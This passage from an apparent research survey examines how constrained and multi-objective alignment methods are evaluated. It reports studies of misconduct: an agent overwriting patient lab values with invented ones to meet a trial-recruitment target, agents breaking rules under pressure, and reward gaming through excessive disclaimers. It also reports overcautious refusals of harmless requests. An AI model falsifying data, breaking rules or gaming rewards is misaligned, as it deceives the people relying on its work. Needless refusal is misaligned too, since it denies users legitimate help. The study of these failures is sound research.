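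Within one experiment, hypervolume also seems to rank methods sensibly when the rewards conflict. On both BeaverTails pairs, its top three methods are the same as the inner product's, in the same order. MAESTRO also stayed first under different reward models, which would be unlikely if its lead came only from exploiting the original ones.

The argument against hypervolume is that it inherits every fault of the rewards. It counts a refusal to discuss yoghurt as progress on harmlessness, and a short reply as progress on humour. The collapse of Rewards-in-Context shows that a method can produce a respectable front on the training rewards but not on other reward models. Using a different kind of judge can also change a ranking. The reward models rated the two versions of GAPO about equally, with average scores of 7.70 for $p=1$ and 7.24 for $p=2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 11.19 and 11.23 on HH-RLHF.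 GPT-4o compared their answers on a different set of prompts and rated $p=1$ clearly better.

The second argument is stronger for judging whether a model serves people's values. Hypervolume can show which algorithm better optimises a given set of rewards, which is useful for developing algorithms. But whether the improvement matters to users depends on how well the reward models reflect their values, and a more complete front under the same reward models is no evidence of that.

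Some papers from 2026 add judges besides the reward models. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports hypervolume, inverted generational distance, the spread of the front and a measure of whether the model follows the preference weights. It also has a language model rate the answers, but only with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally. The language model therefore rates one point in the middle of the front, and the reward models alone score the rest.

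*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare each answer with a reference answer, once for overall quality and once for each objective, with the order of the two answers randomised. Applying this procedure to every set of weights would give a front of win rates. Win rates range from 0% to 100%, so the reference point could always be zero. Hypervolumes would then be comparable between papers that used the same judge, prompts and reference answers, although they would still depend on the judge's biases.

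*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) compares models using votes from a public website where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. It treats coding, mathematics and instruction following as three objectives and excludes a model from the front only if another is better on all three, which left three models on the front. The method selects which pairs to compare next, so it needs fewer votes to identify the front at a given level of confidence.

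That experiment compared finished models from different developers, not settings of one steerable model. Li and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own work, that there is no widely used way to check whether answers reflect the user's weights. The voting method could help by treating the 11 settings of one model as contestants, with separate votes on harmlessness and helpfulness. A rank correlation between the weights and the resulting scores would then show whether people notice the difference the weights are supposed to make.

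## Whether gains in simulated tasks carry over to language models

A PPO run on CRAX's robot arm takes 13 minutes, while a single run of MORLHF on a language model with seven billion parameters took about nine GPU hours. If progress on simulated tasks carried over to language models, researchers could do most of their testing cheaply. There are three separate claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

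- The ranking claim is that an algorithm that beats its rivals on simulated tasks also beats them on language models. To test it, researchers would train the same algorithms in both settings, tune them equally and compare the two orders. Agreement among three algorithms would mean little, because two random orders of three match one time in six. With six algorithms, the chance is 1 in 720.
- The metric claim is that a better cost, hypervolume or expected utility still indicates a better policy. To test it, researchers would score the same language models in an independent way, preferably with human raters, and see whether the order stays the same.
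- The failure claim is that problems seen in simulators also occur in language models. One clear case shows that a failure is possible, so this claim is the easiest to support, but showing how often the failure happens takes much more work.

Algorithm rankings do not carry over reliably even between suites of simulated robot tasks, which weakens the case that they carry over to language models. P3O came first in CRAX but exceeded the cost limit on all eight of OmniSafe's navigation tasks.

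### Studies that come close to a test

No published study seems to rank the same algorithms on both simulated tasks and language models. LEMUR, the method that Adikari and colleagues proposed in July 2026, was tested on four simulated control tasks: a lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. It trains no language model, although its full title refers to "learning to align" from preference feedback.

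As in language-model training, LEMUR's agent never sees the true rewards. In the main experiments, two scripted teachers with conflicting goals, such as speed and low energy use, compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. LEMUR learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons and trains a population of six policies against these models. Because the tasks are simulated, Adikari and colleagues can still score the policies on the true rewards.

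In simulation, researchers can also compare the learned reward models with the true rewards, which is rarely possible with language models. The rank correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.945 on one running robot, 0.710 on the other and 0.520 on the robot arm. LEMUR's clearest lead in hypervolume was on the robot with the most accurate reward models, where it scored 3.67 million against 2.27 million for PbMORL, a method that pools all the feedback into one model. On the other three tasks, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between seeds.

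Another baseline, MORAL, learns its rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed. On one of the running robots, its true returns peaked midway through training and then fell steadily. Adikari and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving away from the behaviour that the reward models had learned from. Language models trained for too long against a fixed reward model show the same pattern, so this is good evidence for the failure claim. But the standard suites can't reproduce the problem, because their agents train on the same rewards that the benchmark uses to score them.

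*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* covers both settings but uses a different algorithm in each. One trains a small language model under a cost threshold, and the other learns to explore an environment as widely as possible. The paper also proves that constrained reinforcement learning is a special case of a more general game, in which an opponent picks the least favourable version of the objective. In the constrained case, the opponent picks the penalty weights. This shared mathematics explains why one algorithm can run in both settings, but it can't be used to predict how well that algorithm will perform compared with others.

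Readers cannot make the comparison by combining separate papers either. Both literatures include versions of PPO-Lagrangian (Safe RLHF uses one for language models), but its competitors are algorithms such as CPO, FOCOPS and P3O on robots, and methods such as SACPO and rectified policy optimisation on language models.

### How the two settings differ

Without a direct test, the best guide is to ask which differences between the settings could change a ranking.

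The most important difference is that a simulator computes its cost exactly, while a language model is trained against learned scores. Suppose a stronger algorithm searches more candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that answer quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the learned scorer is exact except that, one time in a thousand, it gives the top score to an answer of average quality.

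| Answers searched | Quality with an exact scorer | Quality with the flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |

The strongest search ranks first with the exact scorer but last with the flawed one, because 63% of the time it finds an answer that the flawed scorer has scored wrongly. A ranking of methods by optimising power can therefore reverse when the score is learned, even if the scorer is right 99.9% of the time.

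Such errors have occurred in real training runs. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming, reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to exploit an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Hand-written simulator rewards also have loopholes, like the submarine's free braking, but exploiting them cannot lower an algorithm's rank.

Episodes also differ in length. A robot in a 1,000-step episode has to predict how its current action will affect later costs, and some algorithms, such as Sauté, are designed mainly to manage a cost budget over time. That ability is of no use when the whole episode is a single answer. It could matter for language-model agents that take many actions in a row, so simulated results may be more relevant to agents than to chatbots.

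A third difference is the starting point. A simulated robot usually begins with random movements, and the four-legged Doggo often failed to learn to walk under a constraint. A language model can already write well before safety training begins, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. An algorithm that did badly on robots because the constraint interfered with learning basic skills might therefore do well on language models. The nearest simulated equivalent is to train without a constraint and add it later, which improved results on one CRAX task and worsened them on another.

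Finally, nobody in a simulator is trying to make the robot fail. Ray and colleagues randomized the layouts in Safety Gym to encourage robustness, but all the layouts come from one distribution. Language model users choose their own prompts, and some of them look for weaknesses. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand leads to a harmful answer. A test with 500 random prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures, but a user who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a skilled attacker needs far fewer prompts. The algorithm with the lowest average cost on ordinary prompts may not be the best at resisting such a search.

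*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that constraints reduce reward hacking and make adversarial prompts less effective, because the model has learned to avoid forbidden content altogether. It cites the Safety Gym paper, among others, for both claims. The Safety Gym experiments involved neither prompts nor learned rewards, so they can support these claims only if their results carry over to language models.

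### The 2019 case for constraints

Ray and colleagues considered dangers beyond robotics, such as a question-answering system that misleads people about medical emergencies. They also replied to an objection from research on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. According to the objection, designers often write rewards that turn out to encourage the wrong behaviour, and constrained reinforcement learning only moves this problem to the constraint's cost function, which designers can get wrong in the same way. Many alignment researchers would rather learn people's goals from data than write them by hand.

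Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches complement each other, since any technique for learning a reward from people can also learn a cost. They conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn, because the learner has fewer possibilities to search. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a cost for hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building.

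Later work supports part of this. Safe RLHF showed that a cost model can learn from human labels, and its crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. The prediction about transfer remains largely untested. Other researchers have reused the cost model, but for the same kind of task, which is scoring answers to prompts.

The MAESTRO experiments also support the objection. One harmlessness reward favoured refusals to harmless questions, and a constraint based on that score would have enforced the same mistake. Moving the problem from the reward to the cost can still help if the cost is easier to specify or check. This argument is weaker for language models than for robots, because a robot hitting a person is a fairly clear event that sensors can detect, while whether an answer is harmful often depends on who is asking and why.

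### MACHIAVELLI

Benchmarks that give language-model agents both a goal and a constraint provide more direct evidence, mostly about failures. An early one, MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023), consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player chooses from a list of actions, and labels record how many points each action earns and whether it involves deception, theft, killing or other harm.

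Reinforcement learning agents and language models can play the same games, which makes MACHIAVELLI unusual. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared them on ten of the games:

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
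| Points-only agent, steered after training | 15.6 | 100 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 |
| LLaMA 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 |

Training with a fixed penalty removed about nine tenths of the violations the agent committed beyond the level of random play, and lowered its score by 7%. The steered agent, which Mujtaba and colleagues proposed, mixes the trained agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier that recognises harmful actions. It therefore needs no retraining, but at the strength shown it lost almost half of the points.

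The language model commits few violations because it accomplishes little, scoring barely above random choices. LLaMA 2 7B is also a small model from 2023, and nobody trained it on the games, so the table does not show how a training method would rank in each setting.

Mujtaba and colleagues also found that one harm can replace another. When they steered agents by one type of harm, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. A single merged cost, like the one in the Safety Gym experiments, would hide this substitution.

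### Balancing several objectives in BioBlue

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep several objectives in balance over time. They used four simple text simulations:

1. Harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it.
2. Keep one quantity close to a target despite random changes.
3. Do the same for two independent quantities.
4. Divide up to 10 units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance.

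Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two older and relatively small models, ten times each. Each run lasted 100 steps. At every step, the model received the full history and a separate reward for each objective.

Both models did well with one target, but when given two they often began sensibly and then let one quantity grow without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption. At step 99 it added 325 units to a quantity with a target of 100, leaving it 10,984 above that target. According to the published formula, that step earned a reward of 325 and a penalty of 109,840.

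In one run of the fourth simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same stock from step 11 to the end. Its harvest rewards totaled about 254, compared with about 337 if it had ended with equal stocks. Its penalties for imbalance totaled more than 21,000. An instruction to balance the two stocks improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

The language models' choice of extremes resembles the result of using weighted sums on the concave Deep Sea Treasure map, but the cause must be different, because extremes maximise the weighted score on that map but made the language models' total reward much worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own earlier actions, or that training on linear sums of rewards may have taught them to favour extremes, but they did not test these explanations.

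The experiment's results consist of selected runs and descriptions of patterns, without failure rates. They therefore show that these two models can lose track of an objective, but not how often this happens or whether newer models share the problem.

### Performance targets against rules

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under pressure to reach a performance target. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent works through a command line and has rules to follow. Each scenario has one version that tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target and another that only mentions what reaching it would bring.

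In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database contains 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory value of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. Only 30 patients are therefore eligible, so the agent cannot honestly meet the target. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the 25 values as possible typing errors and overwrote them with invented ones.

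Four language models rate each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. A 2026 revision of the paper reports results for 12 models, six of which are shown here:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 1.82 |
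| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 2.56 |

Claude Opus 4.7's perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% of scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-lowest violation rate of the 12 models but the tenth-best average severity score. This can happen because ratings of 1 and 2, which include negligence, raise the average without counting as violations. The share of runs in violation and the average severity can give conflicting rankings, as they can with the robots, so the metrics' known weaknesses also apply to language models.

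Newer models were not reliably safer. Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors and found that the newer model had a lower violation rate in five cases and a higher one in four. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance would explain. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2%.

Many of the models could recognise their violations afterwards. When they judged their own runs, Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17. A more accurate cost model would therefore not be enough to prevent such violations, because the agent also has to act on what it recognises.

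Behaviour also varied between scenarios that looked almost the same. In two of them, the agent checks whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models violated the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. This casts some doubt on the 2019 prediction that constraints transfer between tasks, but it does not test the prediction directly, because nobody trained these models on a cost function for falsifying data.

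Li, Fung and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test whose rates do not estimate how often agents break rules in normal use.

### Rules that the agent has to find

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to the robot suites in one respect, because its violation score does not depend on a learned model. After each run, a program checks the records to see whether the agent changed something it was supposed to leave alone. The benchmark simulates seven organisations with staff, documents and work tools. In each of its 97 scenarios, the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim that is on hold for a fraud review. The compliant choice is to do as much as the rules allow, stop and report back.

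The same rule appears either in the user's instruction or in an internal document. In half of these runs, the agent is under pressure to finish. It has instructions to see the task through, and if it stops early, an automatic message sends it back to work up to six times. The table gives the average violation rates of 12 open models:

| Where the rule appears | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
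| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. With document rules and pressure, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Fixed penalties become too weak when rewards are scaled up. Similarly, stronger pressure to reach the goal seems to outweigh a language model's tendency to follow rules, though the agents in Unfinished-Bench weren't being trained and had no explicit penalty weight.

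The robot suites have no equivalent to the effect of a rule's location, because an action's cost in a constrained Markov decision process does not depend on where the agent learned about the rule. Without pressure, however, Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5% of rules when the user stated them and 66.0% of the same rules when they were in a document. An algorithm could satisfy its constraint throughout training and still produce an agent that ignores rules from another source.

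Excessive caution appears here too. A third version of each scenario has no rule, so the agent may take the action that would otherwise be a violation. gpt-oss-20b took that action least often and frequently used no work tools, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute some of its apparent compliance to a failure to carry out the task.

ODCV-Bench and Unfinished-Bench test finished models and do not compare training algorithms, so they can support the failure claim but not the ranking claim. To adapt Unfinished-Bench to test rankings, researchers could train one open model with several constrained algorithms on some of the scenarios, test the resulting models on the rest, and compare the algorithms' ranking with their ranking on a robot suite. Because a program scores the violations, errors in a cost model could not distort the result.

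### Harmful answers and needless refusals in released models

Chatbot developers face a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones. They publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. That result alone does not show whether the model also refuses legitimate requests.

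Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page reports results for 26 language models on two sets of prompts, harmless ones that sound sensitive, which the model should answer, and toxic ones, which it should refuse. A program classifies the answers by looking for typical refusal phrases, so a harmful answer that begins with an apology could be counted as a refusal. The published sample has 150 prompts per set, so even a perfect score on one set is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%.

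Like win rates, these two rates would suit hypervolume better than reward-model scores do, because zero is a natural reference point for them. For a single model, the hypervolume is then the product of the two rates. A model that gets 90% right on both sets scores 0.81, one that answers 70% of the harmless prompts and refuses every toxic one scores 0.70, and one that refuses everything scores 0. But the product weights both kinds of error equally, which makes little sense if the toxic prompts include requests for help with weapons. The constrained alternative is to set a maximum rate of harmful answers, exclude the models that exceed it, and compare the rest by how many harmless prompts they answer.

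Developers also publish specifications of model behavior that contain many more aims than these two. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's specification into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197. An automated auditor tries to provoke violations in multi-turn conversations, and the paper compares the results with each developer's system card. Claude's violation rate on Anthropic's rules fell from 15.0% for Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6.

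The audit concludes that models follow their own developer's specification much better with each generation, while ODCV-Bench found no reliable improvement. These findings can both be correct, because the audit tests each model in conversation against its own developer's rules, while ODCV-Bench tests every model on the same conflicts between meeting a target and following a rule. A lower violation rate on one test of language models is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be lower on another, and a lower rate among simulated robots is probably weaker evidence still.
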